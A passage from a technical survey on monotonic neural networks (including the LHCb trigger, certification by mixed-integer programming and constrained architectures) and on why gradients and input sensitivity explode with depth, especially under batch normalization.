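An unconstrained network learned the opposite for the largest distances. Few of the wanted particles live much longer than 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so very distant decays were rare in the simulated training data. Background events were more common at those distances, such as those in which a particle hit the detector material and created new ones. The network therefore rejected the most distant decays, and its signal efficiency, the share of wanted particles it kept, fell as their lifetime increased.

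Rejecting these events gave the highest overall efficiency on the training sample, so it was not a sign of a poor fit. But the longest-lived particles are often the most interesting to study, and some proposed explanations of dark matter predict new particles that live even longer. Nobody could include every such possibility in the training data. The physicists therefore used the constraint to add a preference that the labels did not contain.

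With a monotonic network, the efficiency was nearly uniform above a few picoseconds, though the efficiency averaged over all lifetimes fell by a few percent. Decision trees with a monotonicity constraint gave similar results, but their jagged decision boundary could make the efficiency jump suddenly, which complicates later measurements. The network was also small, with four inputs and three layers of width 20, and ran four times as fast as the baseline decision trees. LHCb adopted the design for Run 3, the data-taking period that began in 2022. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the network performed better than the decision trees used in Run 2.

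Monotonicity in the inputs did not fully solve the lifetime problem. *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes* (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks in the second stage of the trigger, which select combinations of two or three tracks. Their scores must rise with the lowest track momentum and with a measure of how clearly the tracks miss the collision point. But lifetime is not an input, and other features change along with it, so the score can still fall as lifetime increases. For example, a score of $x_1 - 2x_2$ rises with $x_1$ when $x_2$ is fixed, but falls if both inputs increase by the same amount.

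This became important in Run 3, when the average number of visible collisions per proton bunch crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The software sometimes combined tracks from different collisions, and the result could look like a particle with a very long lifetime. This extra background can lead even a network that is monotonic in the chosen features to penalize long lifetimes again.

Albrecht and colleagues added a penalty during training for dependence between the score and the lifetime. Without it, the efficiency of the two-track network fell by about 2.5 percentage points per picosecond in simulated decays beyond 4 picoseconds. The better of two penalties reduced this to 1.1 points. For the three-track network, the decline went from 2.2 to 0.7 points per picosecond, though the 0.7 is uncertain by more than half a point.

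LHCb also limits the slope of small networks that identify muons and electrons in the first stage of the trigger (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*). Under normal conditions, these networks performed identically to networks without an effective limit, and small detector distortions barely affected either. When a simulation shifted two muon stations by 20 millimeters in opposite directions, far more than anyone expects in operation, the slope-limited network kept 83% of muons and the other kept 75%.

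CERN has shut down the collider for an upgrade and plans to restart it in 2030 (Conover, 2026, *CERN shutters the Large Hadron Collider for a major transformation*), so none of these networks is currently selecting new collisions.

### Why one-variable plots miss violations

An obvious check for monotonicity is to take one example, vary a single input, and plot the output. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) show in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* that a network can pass this check and still be non-monotonic. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records for 6,172 people arrested in Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Increasing any of four of its 13 features should never lower the predicted risk: prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanors and other convictions.

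Liu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with a penalty for violations of monotonicity. For one person in the data, they plotted the predicted risk against each of four features, varying one at a time, and it rose in all four plots. Yet they found a second input that got a higher risk score than this person, even though its values were no higher on any of the four features and the same on the rest.

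A small network with two inputs between 0 and 1 shows how this can happen:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 3\,\rho(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(1, 1)$ the score is 2. Lowering either input alone from 1 to 0 steadily lowers the score to 1, so both plots look right. But at $(0, 0)$ the score is 3. Where $x_1 + x_2 < 1$, the last term is active and the score falls at a rate of 2 as either input rises. The two plots through $(1, 1)$ don't cover that region.

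Any joint violation like this implies that the score falls somewhere as a single input rises. A plot could reveal this fall, but only from the right starting point, and 13 features give far too many starting points to try.

Monotonicity violations are common in networks trained without a constraint. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary ReLU networks on four datasets. One was Auto MPG, where predicted fuel economy should fall as a car's weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises. When they searched along one of these features, they found violations for up to half of the cars. Across the four datasets, the share was as high as 98%.

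### Testing the whole input domain

A complete test has to find the smallest partial derivative with respect to any of the constrained inputs, over the whole domain. Liu and colleagues compute this minimum exactly for a ReLU network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, \rho(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Each hidden unit is either on or off. Write $z_i = 1$ if unit $i$ is on and $z_i = 0$ if it is off. The derivative with respect to input $k$ is then a sum over the units that are on, and the test is to find

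$$U = \min_{x,\,k}\ \sum_i a_i w_{ik} z_i,$$

where $k$ ranges over the inputs that should be monotonic. If $U \geq 0$, the network passes.

The $z_i$ can't vary freely, because some combinations of units are never on together. Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ be the smallest and largest values that $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ can take in the domain. The constraints

$$l_i(1 - z_i) \;\leq\; w_i \cdot x + b_i \;\leq\; u_i z_i, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

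tie each switch to the input. If the middle term is positive, the right-hand inequality forces $z_i = 1$. If it is negative, the left-hand one forces $z_i = 0$. Everything is linear apart from the requirement that the switches be whole numbers, which makes this a *mixed-integer linear program*, a standard type of problem with good commercial solvers. In the two-input example, the derivative is $1 - 3z$, with $z = 1$ possible at $(0, 0)$, so the minimum is −2 and the network fails.

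With 100 hidden units, the test took less than four seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores. The worst-case running time grows exponentially, and Liu and colleagues consider an exact answer impractical at around 1,000 integer variables. But solvers can stop early and return a lower bound on $U$, and a bound of zero or more is enough to certify the network.

Depth is a bigger obstacle. The derivative of a deep network contains products of switches from different layers, and making the problem linear again takes a new variable for every path through the network. A network with three hidden layers of 20 units has $20^3 = 8{,}000$ such paths. Liu and colleagues instead split a deep network into two-layer blocks and require each block to be monotonic. This guarantees that the whole network is monotonic, but a monotonic network can contain non-monotonic blocks, so this version can reject a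 network that is monotonic.

### Penalties and repairs

A test detects violations but doesn't remove them. The simplest remedy during training is to add a penalty on negative derivatives to the loss:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k \max\Big(0,\, -\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k}(x)\Big)^2.$$

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Liu and colleagues estimate it from 1,024 random points in the domain, drawing new points at every training step.

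The penalty works with any architecture, but it guarantees nothing between the sampled points. Extend the two-input example to 13 inputs, with $f(x) = \sum_i x_i + 3\rho(1 - \sum_i x_i)$. The score now falls only where all the inputs add up to less than 1, a corner that takes up

$$\frac{1}{13!} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-10}$$

of the unit cube. Ten thousand training steps would draw about ten million points, and the chance that even one of them lands in the corner is roughly 1 in 600. Yet real cases might well cluster there, if low values on every feature are common. Placing the penalty on the training examples instead would cover such a cluster, but leave out the regions where data are missing.

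Liu and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with their test, which provides the entire guarantee. They train the network, compute $U$ or a lower bound on it, and if the network fails, multiply the penalty's weight by ten and train again. With the plain penalty, $U$ always came out slightly below zero, so they had to adjust the penalty with a small constant.

Another option is to leave the network as it is and correct its predictions. Sivaraman and colleagues replace each prediction by the highest one that the network gives to any input with equal or lower values on the monotonic features:

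$$f^{u}(x) = \max_{x' \leq x} f(x'),$$

with the other features held fixed. Raising $x$ only adds candidates to the search, so the maximum can't fall. There is also a lower version, which takes the minimum over equal or higher values. In the two-input example, the upper version predicts 3 everywhere, which is monotonic but useless, while the lower one gives $\max(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever does better on the training data. On Auto MPG with all three features constrained, the mean squared error went from 9.33 to 9.63, a small change next to the variation between runs.

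Each corrected prediction requires its own search, which took a few seconds on Auto MPG and longer for larger networks. This is still much faster than finding the worst violation anywhere in the domain, which took 48 minutes for a single feature.

### Building monotonicity into the network

Networks whose architecture can only represent monotonic functions don't need to be tested for monotonicity or repaired. The oldest approach is to make all the weights non-negative. Each layer then preserves order, so the whole network does too.

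With ReLU, however, non-negative weights allow only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the ReLU of a convex function. Since the input is linear, and therefore convex, the output of every layer is convex too. Such a network can't level off, so if it is given data from the logarithm, which rises more and more slowly, its best least-squares fit is a straight line.

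For a long time, people usually avoided this by using activations that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid. These can slow training because their derivatives are close to zero where they are flat. They also bound the network's output, so it can't follow a trend far beyond the data.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, show that ReLU is enough if the weights are non-positive instead. Two sign changes cancel, so an even number of layers is still non-decreasing. But the shapes are different. For example,

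$$-\rho(1 - x) = \min(x - 1,\, 0)$$

rises until $x = 1$ and then stays flat, which no ReLU network with non-negative weights can do. Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of this kind can approximate any monotonic function. In the proof, the early layers mark out the region where the target reaches each level, and the last layer adds up the steps.

The theorem concerns what such a network can represent, and training one is harder. If the biases start at zero, whole layers can switch off and leave a parameter gradient of zero. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer with unrestricted weights, separated into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$:

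$$W^+ \rho(x) + W^- \rho(-x) + b.$$

Both terms are non-decreasing, because $\rho(-x)$ falls as $x$ rises and $W^-$ reverses it.

The design of Kitouni and colleagues leaves the signs of the weights alone and limits the slope. Start with a network $g$ that satisfies

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \leq \lambda \sum_i |x_i - y_i|,$$

which they enforce by rescaling the weights during training. Then add a linear term for each input in the set $I$ that should be monotonic:

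$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i.$$

To prove that $f$ is monotonic, raise one of these inputs by $t > 0$. The network $g$ can fall by at most $\lambda t$, and the linear term rises by exactly $\lambda t$:

$$f(x + t e_i) - f(x) = \big[g(x + t e_i) - g(x)\big] + \lambda t \;\geq\; -\lambda t + \lambda t = 0.$$

The same argument shows that $f$ rises by at most $2\lambda t$, so its slope in each of these inputs lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. The proof holds everywhere, even far from any data.

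Because input changes are measured by the sum of their absolute values, the limit $\lambda$ applies to each partial derivative of $g$ separately. For $f$ to be flat in two monotonic inputs at once, $g$ must fall at rate $\lambda$ in both. A Euclidean limit of $\lambda$ would rule this out, because the input gradient of $g$ would then have length $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$. ReLU networks with limited weights have trouble reaching the maximum slope, so Kitouni and colleagues use an activation that sorts its inputs instead of setting the negative ones to zero.

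Sartor and colleagues compared several of these methods on standard datasets:

| Network | COMPAS accuracy | Loan default accuracy | Auto MPG squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty plus exact test | 68.8% | 65.2% | not reported |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 |
| Slope limit plus linear term | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Sign-split weights, ReLU | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 |

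The methods have nearly the same classification accuracy, which gives little reason to prefer one for those tasks. On Auto MPG, the last two methods do clearly better than non-negative weights with sigmoids, but the difference between those two is well within the variation across runs.

### Monotonic networks as a tool for verification

Monotonicity also makes a network easier to check. Over a box of inputs, a non-decreasing function is lowest at the lower corner $\underline{x}$ and highest at the upper corner $\overline{x}$, so two evaluations give its exact range. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, extend this to functions that both rise and fall by building a network as the difference of two monotonic ones, $f = p - q$. Then

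$$p(\underline{x}) - q(\overline{x}) \;\leq\; f(x) \;\leq\; p(\overline{x}) - q(\underline{x})$$

for every $x$ in the box.

The choice of $p$ and $q$ determines how tight these bounds are. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - |x - 1|$ between 0 and 2, which takes values from 0 to 1. With $p(x) = x$ and $q(x) = 2\rho(x - 1)$, the bounds are −2 and 2. With $p(x) = \min(x, 1)$ and $q(x) = \rho(x - 1)$, they are −1 and 1. No other choice gives narrower bounds, because their width is at least the total amount by which the function rises and falls, which here is 1 + 1 = 2. Training includes a penalty on the width to favor choices of $p$ and $q$ that give tight bounds.

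In a test with eight-layer networks, the bounds were about 5% wider than those of α-CROWN, a leading method that optimizes its bounds for each problem, and took about 1/20,000 of the time to compute. Results were worse for shallow networks, and with two layers the bounds were on average almost six times as wide as the sampled range of outputs. The tests covered only regression, and the bounds apply to the network, not to the physical system it models.

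Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, do address the system itself by training a monotonic network as a *barrier certificate*, a function that is low at the starting states and high at the unsafe ones. Its value can't cross a threshold in between as the system evolves, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. If the system is also monotonic, so that a higher state now never leads to a lower one later, they can divide the state space into boxes and check only the corners. This let them certify a simulated network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes, using 13,666 samples. The two methods they compared it with either failed to converge or ran out of memory.

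Besides a monotonic network, that proof requires that the system preserve order and that the unsafe states form an upper set, meaning that raising any variable of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Unsafe states form an upper set when traffic density must stay below a limit, but not when a temperature must stay between two limits, because raising a temperature that is too low can make it safe.

### When the constraint is wrong or not enough

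All of these methods assume that the chosen direction is correct. If the true response rises and then falls, a network whose output can only rise will flatten out the fall, even with more data. People must therefore choose carefully which features to constrain, and may have to revise that choice. LHCb, for example, required monotonicity in two of the momentum features of its three-track network only from 2022 to 2024.

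The guarantee also assumes that one input can change while the others stay fixed. Kitouni and colleagues warn about cases where this fails, such as when $x_2 = -x_1$ throughout the data. The function $x_1 + 2x_2$ satisfies the guarantee because it rises with each input when the other is fixed. But in those data the two inputs always change together, and the function equals $-x_1$, so it falls as $x_1$ increases.

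Monotonicity does not limit the slope either. The credit score that jumps between nearly equal incomes has a minimum derivative of zero, so it passes the exact test. The universal approximation proof of Sartor and colleagues relies on steepness, since it lets the weights grow without bound to turn each ramp into a step. Of the designs compared here, only the slope-limited network with a linear term rules out such jumps, and only if $\lambda$ is small on the scale of the inputs.

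## How gradients explode with depth

A single layer needs large weights to be steep, but a deep network can be steep without any steep layers, because each layer amplifies changes that earlier layers have already amplified.

### A product of layers

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a layered network is the product of its layers' Jacobians:

$$J(x) = W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}.$$

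Here $D^{(\ell)}$ is the diagonal matrix of activation derivatives in layer $\ell$. In a ReLU network its diagonal entries are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. The weight matrices are the same for every input, so the slope varies between inputs only because the $D$ matrices do.

If each layer stretches a small change by an average factor of 1.2, then 50 layers multiply it by

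$$1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100.$$

Over 50 layers, an average factor of 0.8 per layer shrinks the gradient to about 0.000014 of its original size. Doubling the depth squares the overall factor, so 100 layers at an average of 1.2 multiply the gradient by about 83 million.

The factors multiply like this only if the change reaching each layer lies in a direction that the layer stretches. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 10, but together they leave every input unchanged. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore an upper limit on the slope, and often a very loose one.

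The parameter gradient contains part of the same product. For one training example and the weights of layer $\ell$, it is

$$\nabla_{W^{(\ell)}} = \delta^{(\ell)} \big(z^{(\ell-1)}\big)^{\!\top}, \qquad \delta^{(\ell)} = D^{(\ell)} \big(W^{(\ell+1)}\big)^{\!\top} D^{(\ell+1)} \cdots \big(W^{(L)}\big)^{\!\top} g,$$

where $g$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's outputs and $z^{(\ell-1)}$ is the signal that enters the layer. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing this gradient, starts with $g$ and works backwards through the layers. If the matrices stretch $g$ on the way, the earliest layers get by far the largest gradients. A step small enough for them is then too small for the last layers to learn anything.

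### Order and chaos in random networks

In an untrained network, the typical factor per layer depends on how widely the random weights are spread. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) calculates this factor for very wide layers. Each weight is drawn from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the layer, and each bias from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma_b^2$. Because every sum has so many random terms, the size of the signal is nearly the same in every such network, and a simple formula tracks it from layer to layer. This approach is called mean-field theory.

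Its central quantity is

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the activation, $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and $q$ is the mean squared input to a unit once the signal has settled. On average, one layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change by $\chi$, so it multiplies the length by about $\sqrt{\chi}$. For ReLU, $\phi'$ is 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. A weight variance of $2.88/N$ then produces the factor of 1.2, and $1.28/N$ produces 0.8.

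When $\chi$ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*. Nearby inputs converge as they pass through the layers, and a deep enough network gives them almost the same output. When $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic phase*, and nearby inputs separate. Poole and colleagues simulated networks with tanh, an S-shaped activation that levels off at −1 and 1. The length of a signal settled within about 4 layers, but the similarity between two signals took about 20. In the chaotic phase, the similarity settles at a fixed value below 1, so the inputs eventually stop separating, though closer pairs take more layers to reach that value.

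In ReLU networks without biases, if $\chi$ is above 1, the signal and a small change to it both grow by a factor of $\sqrt{\chi}$ per layer, so the change never grows relative to the signal. Two inputs can move further apart in absolute terms while becoming more alike in direction.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, extended the theory to backpropagation. For layers of equal width, the typical squared size of $\delta$ follows

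$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{(\ell)})^2\big] = \chi\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^{(\ell+1)})^2\big],$$

so the same $\chi$ governs both directions. Gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. In the ordered phase, the similarity between two signals approaches its final value over a depth of about

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\log \chi}$$

layers, which is 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and about 100 for $\chi = 0.99$. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that training worked as long as the depth was not much greater than this scale. At the boundary, where $\chi = 1$, the scale is infinite, so very deep networks should be trainable only close to it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the boundary altogether, because two copies of the same input then pass through different units and come out different.

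The theory assumes very wide layers and treats the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass. It describes untrained networks, but the logarithm of $\chi$ is closely related to the Lyapunov exponent, a growth rate that researchers have also measured in trained networks.

### Exploding gradients without a steep response

A network can have exploding gradients during training without being sensitive to its input, and vice versa, even though one number controls both kinds of growth in a random network.

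Consider a network with two weights, $f(x) = w_2\,\rho(w_1 x)$, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and squared loss. On the example $x = 1$, $y = 0$, it outputs 1, and the derivative of the loss is 2 for both weights. Now divide $w_1$ by 1000 and multiply $w_2$ by 1000. For any positive $c$, $\rho(cx) = c\,\rho(x)$, so the function is the same as before and so is its input gradient at every point. But the derivatives of the loss are now

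$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_1} = 2 \times 1000 = 2000, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_2} = 2 \times 0.001 = 0.002.$$

The same trick works for a whole ReLU layer if its biases shrink along with its weights. *The exploding gradient problem demystified* (Philipp, Song and Carbonell, 2017) proves more generally that, for any trainable network and any growth rate, another network makes the same predictions and reaches the same error in the same number of steps, but has Jacobians between layers that grow exponentially at that rate.

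The one-weight model with slope 1000 had a steep response but a parameter gradient of zero. The same can happen at any depth. When a network fits its data exactly, the squared loss gives $g = 0$, so every $\delta$ is zero, however large the matrices are.

In classification, where the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, the loss gradient can even shrink as the network gets steeper. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by a margin of 1. The size of each entry of $g$ is then the probability of the wrong class, about 0.27. If the last layer's weights and biases grow tenfold, the network becomes ten times as steep and the margin rises to 10, but the probability of the wrong class drops to about 0.000045.

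### Initialization, residual connections and clipping

Each standard remedy for exploding gradients changes a different part of the product. Most were designed to make training work, not to limit the slope of the trained network.

Careful *initialization* sets $\chi$ close to 1 at the start of training, usually with a weight variance of $2/N$ for ReLU and $1/N$ for tanh. This controls only the average stretch across directions. A large square Gaussian matrix with variance $1/N$ preserves a vector's squared length on average, but it stretches some directions by a factor of nearly 2 and shrinks others almost to zero. Orthogonal matrices only rotate and reflect, so they preserve the length of every vector. Neither method constrains the weights once training changes them, and the networks that Gamba and colleagues measured started out nearly flat and became steep as they fitted the data.

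*Residual connections* add a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + r(x)$ and its Jacobian is $I + R$, with $R$ the Jacobian of $r$. Philipp and colleagues explain their effect with the Pythagorean theorem. Suppose the two parts are equally long and perpendicular, and that $r$ alone would amplify a change by 1.2 relative to the signal. The shortcut passes the change on unamplified, so the block as a whole amplifies it by

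$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1.2^2}{2}} \approx 1.10.$$

Over 50 blocks this comes to about 144 instead of 9,100.

Multiplying out the $I + R$ factors for 50 blocks gives $2^{50}$ terms, one for each choice of blocks that a change can pass through or bypass. If no $R$ stretches anything by more than 0.1, all the terms that pass through 25 or more blocks add up to at most about $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$. Philipp and colleagues build on an earlier argument that such a network behaves like a collection of much shallower ones. But the slope can still grow without limit as depth increases. If all 50 blocks stretch the same direction by a factor of 1.1, the total stretch is $1.1^{50} \approx 117$.

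*Gradient clipping* leaves the network alone and shortens the parameter gradient whenever its length exceeds a chosen limit $c$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \;\leftarrow\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{c}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\|}\Big).$$

This limits how far the weights can move in one step, which prevents a single huge gradient from ruining the training, but it doesn't limit where the weights end up. For example, suppose the one-weight model $f(x) = wx$ is trained on the example $x = 0.001$, $y = 1$, starting from $w = 0$. Its parameter gradient starts at −0.002 and shrinks toward zero. A limit of 1 would never apply, yet with enough steps the weight, which is also the slope, approaches 1000. In the rescaled two-weight network, the same limit would cut a gradient of 2000 to 1, although that network's slope is never more than 1.

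### Batch normalization and exploding gradients

*Batch normalization* rescales the signal inside the network. During training, the network processes examples in batches. For each unit, batch normalization takes the inputs $h_i$ that the unit receives from the examples in the batch, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h_i = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

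where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) This keeps the signal at a constant size through any number of layers.

Philipp and colleagues disputed the view, held by many researchers in the mid-2010s, that normalization and careful initialization had largely solved exploding gradients. They measured relative changes to avoid being misled by rescaling. Their *gradient scale coefficient* is the percentage by which a later layer's output changes when an earlier layer's output changes by 1% in a random direction. Dividing one layer by 1000 and multiplying the next by 1000 leaves the coefficient unchanged.

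They computed it for seven kinds of untrained network with 50 linear layers of width 100. It grew exponentially in four of them: batch normalization with ReLU, batch normalization with tanh, layer normalization (which normalizes across the units of a layer for one input at a time) with tanh, and SELU, an activation designed to keep the signal at a constant size. It did not in the other three, which used plain ReLU, plain tanh, and layer normalization with ReLU. So adding batch normalization to a ReLU network caused an explosion.

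When Philipp and colleagues trained the four kinds of network with exploding gradients on CIFAR-10, those whose gradients exploded less reached lower training error. The network with batch normalization and ReLU learned essentially nothing from batches of 1,000 images, with a training error above 89%, where guessing gives 90%. The mean and standard deviation of a batch are noisy estimates, with a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 3%. If the layers amplify that noise more than about 32-fold, it becomes larger than the signal. These networks were plain stacks of fully connected layers, and they found that residual connections made it possible to train much deeper ones.

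Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, then derived the growth rate for very wide random networks. With ReLU and large batches, each layer multiplies the squared length of the gradient by

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi - 1} \approx 1.467,$$

which is 1.21 for the length itself, or about 14,500 over 50 layers. At this rate, the 32-fold limit for batches of 1,000 comes after about 18 layers.

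After normalization, half of the ReLUs are off for any given input, so the activation halves the squared length of a small change. The mean square of the ReLU outputs is also one half, but a share $1/\pi$ of it comes from their mean, which is common to all examples and which the next normalization subtracts. That normalization then divides the squared length of the change by the remaining variance, $\tfrac12(1 - 1/\pi)$, which more than offsets the halving, so the change grows overall.

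Choosing a different weight variance can't help, because doubling all the weights in a layer also doubles $\sigma$, and the two changes cancel. Using activations closer to linear slows the growth. For a fully linear network with batches of $B$ examples, the factor is $(B-2)/(B-3)$, and with $B = 64$ the gradient grows only by half over 50 layers. Yang and colleagues also found that a single training step makes the gradients of different layers much closer in size, provided they were not too large initially. This is why shallower networks with batch normalization train well.

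These results assume Gaussian weights. Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* that with random orthogonal weights and linear activations, parameter gradients stay bounded at any depth, as long as no example in the batch is a weighted sum of the others. The bound depends on the batch and becomes infinite as the batch approaches one that violates this condition. Most random batches from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two similar datasets met the condition. In their experiments, gradients exploded when a batch contained the same image twice. Gradients also exploded with tanh activations, but making the activations closer to linear in deeper layers prevented this, and they trained a 1,000-layer network.

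### Exponential sensitivity with orthogonal weights

That exception is where Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, find exponential sensitivity to the input. Their theorem treats a whole batch as a single input, a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix and then rescales every column to length 1, which is batch normalization without the subtraction of the mean. For every depth $m$, they prove that some choice of orthogonal weights gives

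$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m) \;\geq\; C\, e^{\gamma m},$$

with positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$ that don't depend on the depth. Every weight matrix has a largest singular value of exactly 1, so nothing in the weights reveals the problem. The result also holds with the mean subtracted, and for ReLU networks, though the proof for ReLU adds a constant shift that keeps every unit on.

The mechanism depends on the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. Multiplying by a weight matrix and rescaling columns can't raise the rank. But if a matrix has full rank, even barely, suitable weights bring its columns closer and closer to perpendicular. Two batches that start out almost identical therefore end up far apart if only one has full rank.

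Two examples with two features are enough to see this. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two columns, and let each layer rotate the features by the same angle $\varphi$ before rescaling the columns. A short calculation gives

$$\tan\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\tan\theta}{\cos 2\varphi}.$$

A rotation of about 17° makes this a factor of 1.2. If the two columns are identical, $\tan\theta$ is 0 and stays 0. If they differ by an angle of 0.0001 radians, then after 50 layers $\tan\theta$ is about 0.91 and the angle is 42°. These two input batches are 0.0001 apart, but their outputs are at least 0.5 apart. Each layer has only a mild effect, dividing one column by about 1.25 and the other by about 0.67 while the columns are nearly parallel.

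The growth stops once the columns are well separated, so a batch must start very close to lower rank to show a large effect, and it can start closer in a deeper network. This fits the bound of Meterez and colleagues. Soleymani and colleagues also checked how typical the effect is. With two features and weights chosen to increase the separation, the special pairs of inputs moved apart exponentially with depth. For random pairs of nearby inputs, the ratio of output change to input change barely changed with depth, even at the 95th percentile.

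They also show that this can change a decision. With a suitable linear classifier on top, an input has a margin that doesn't shrink with depth, but a change to the input that is exponentially small in the depth flips its class.

To test whether rank matters for real images, they treated each image as a matrix of pixels. Most of the variation in a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image comes from the first few of its 32 singular components, the simple patterns that add up to the image. They added four kinds of noise of equal strength: independent noise in every pixel, noise shared by whole rows, noise shared by whole columns, and noise that changed only the weights of the image's existing components. For the 28-by-28 images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), noise with a variance of 0.01 moved the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8 before they clipped the pixels to the valid range.

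A 56-layer ResNet with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10, was much more robust to noise in the existing components than to the other three kinds of noise. Small convolutional networks with batch normalization showed a similar pattern on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Compared with matching networks without batch normalization, they often kept their accuracy at low noise levels and then lost it more abruptly.

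This gives the rank mechanism limited support. The theorem is about the rank of a batch, with examples as rows and features as columns, but the experiments change the rank of a single image's pixel grid, which batch normalization does not treat as a batch of examples. Row and column noise also did much of the same damage, although it often left measures of the image's rank unchanged or lowered them. Departing from the patterns already in the image seems to matter more than raising its rank. All four kinds of noise were also random, while the theorem is about the worst case.

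### Inference with fixed statistics

When a trained network is in use, batch normalization normally uses a mean and standard deviation fixed at running averages from training, as *DisCoPatch* (2025) describes. It multiplies each unit's input by $\gamma/\sigma$ and shifts it, and the network treats every example separately. An attacker who changes one image therefore can't affect the statistics. Soleymani and colleagues do not discuss this case, which leaves open how much of their result still holds.

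The two-feature example still explodes if the stored statistics come from the batch with identical columns. Each layer is then a fixed linear map that leaves inputs with two equal features, the only kind in the training data, unchanged. But it multiplies changes in one other direction by 1.2, and nothing rescales the result, so these changes grow with every layer. If the statistics come from data whose two columns are perpendicular, the rescaling has no effect and each layer is a rotation with slope 1.

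More generally, take a network with linear activations and $k$ outputs, and suppose the stored statistics match the training data and the last layer has $\gamma = 1$. Let $s$ be the smallest standard deviation of the training data along any direction in input space. Normalization gives each output a standard deviation of 1 over the data, so the network can't have stretched any direction too much:

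$$\|J\|_2 \;\leq\; \frac{\sqrt{k}}{s}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on depth, so in a linear network with fixed statistics, gradients can grow exponentially without limit only in directions in which the training data do not vary. Such directions exist in real datasets. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST are black in every training image.

There is no such limit with ReLU. The derivation of the factor 1.467 uses only the mean and spread of each unit's input over many examples, so it also applies when the statistics are frozen, and a random ReLU network with batch normalization remains exponentially steep. This may not hold for a trained network, because training changes the weights, $\gamma$ and the statistics.

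The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ also makes limits on the weights less effective. If a layer's weights shrink by half, so does $\sigma$, and $\gamma/\sigma$ doubles. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the batch normalization layers in image classifiers became steeper when a limit lowered the largest singular value of the convolutional layers. Removing the batch normalization layers made the classifiers more robust to attack but noticeably less accurate, and could make more complex architectures impossible to train.

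Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared trained networks with and without batch normalization directly. They attacked VGG networks (plain stacks of convolutional layers) of several depths on CIFAR-10 by changing each input value by up to 0.03, after scaling the data to unit variance:

| Layers | Normal accuracy, without / with | Accuracy under attack, without / with |
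|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.3% / 90.5% | 55.6% / 40.6% |
| 11 | 90.4% / 91.2% | 53.7% / 43.8% |
| 13 | 91.7% / 93.0% | 40.3% / 28.5% |
| 16 | not trainable / 92.8% | not trainable / 28.9% |
| 19 | not trainable / 92.7% | not trainable / 30.0% |

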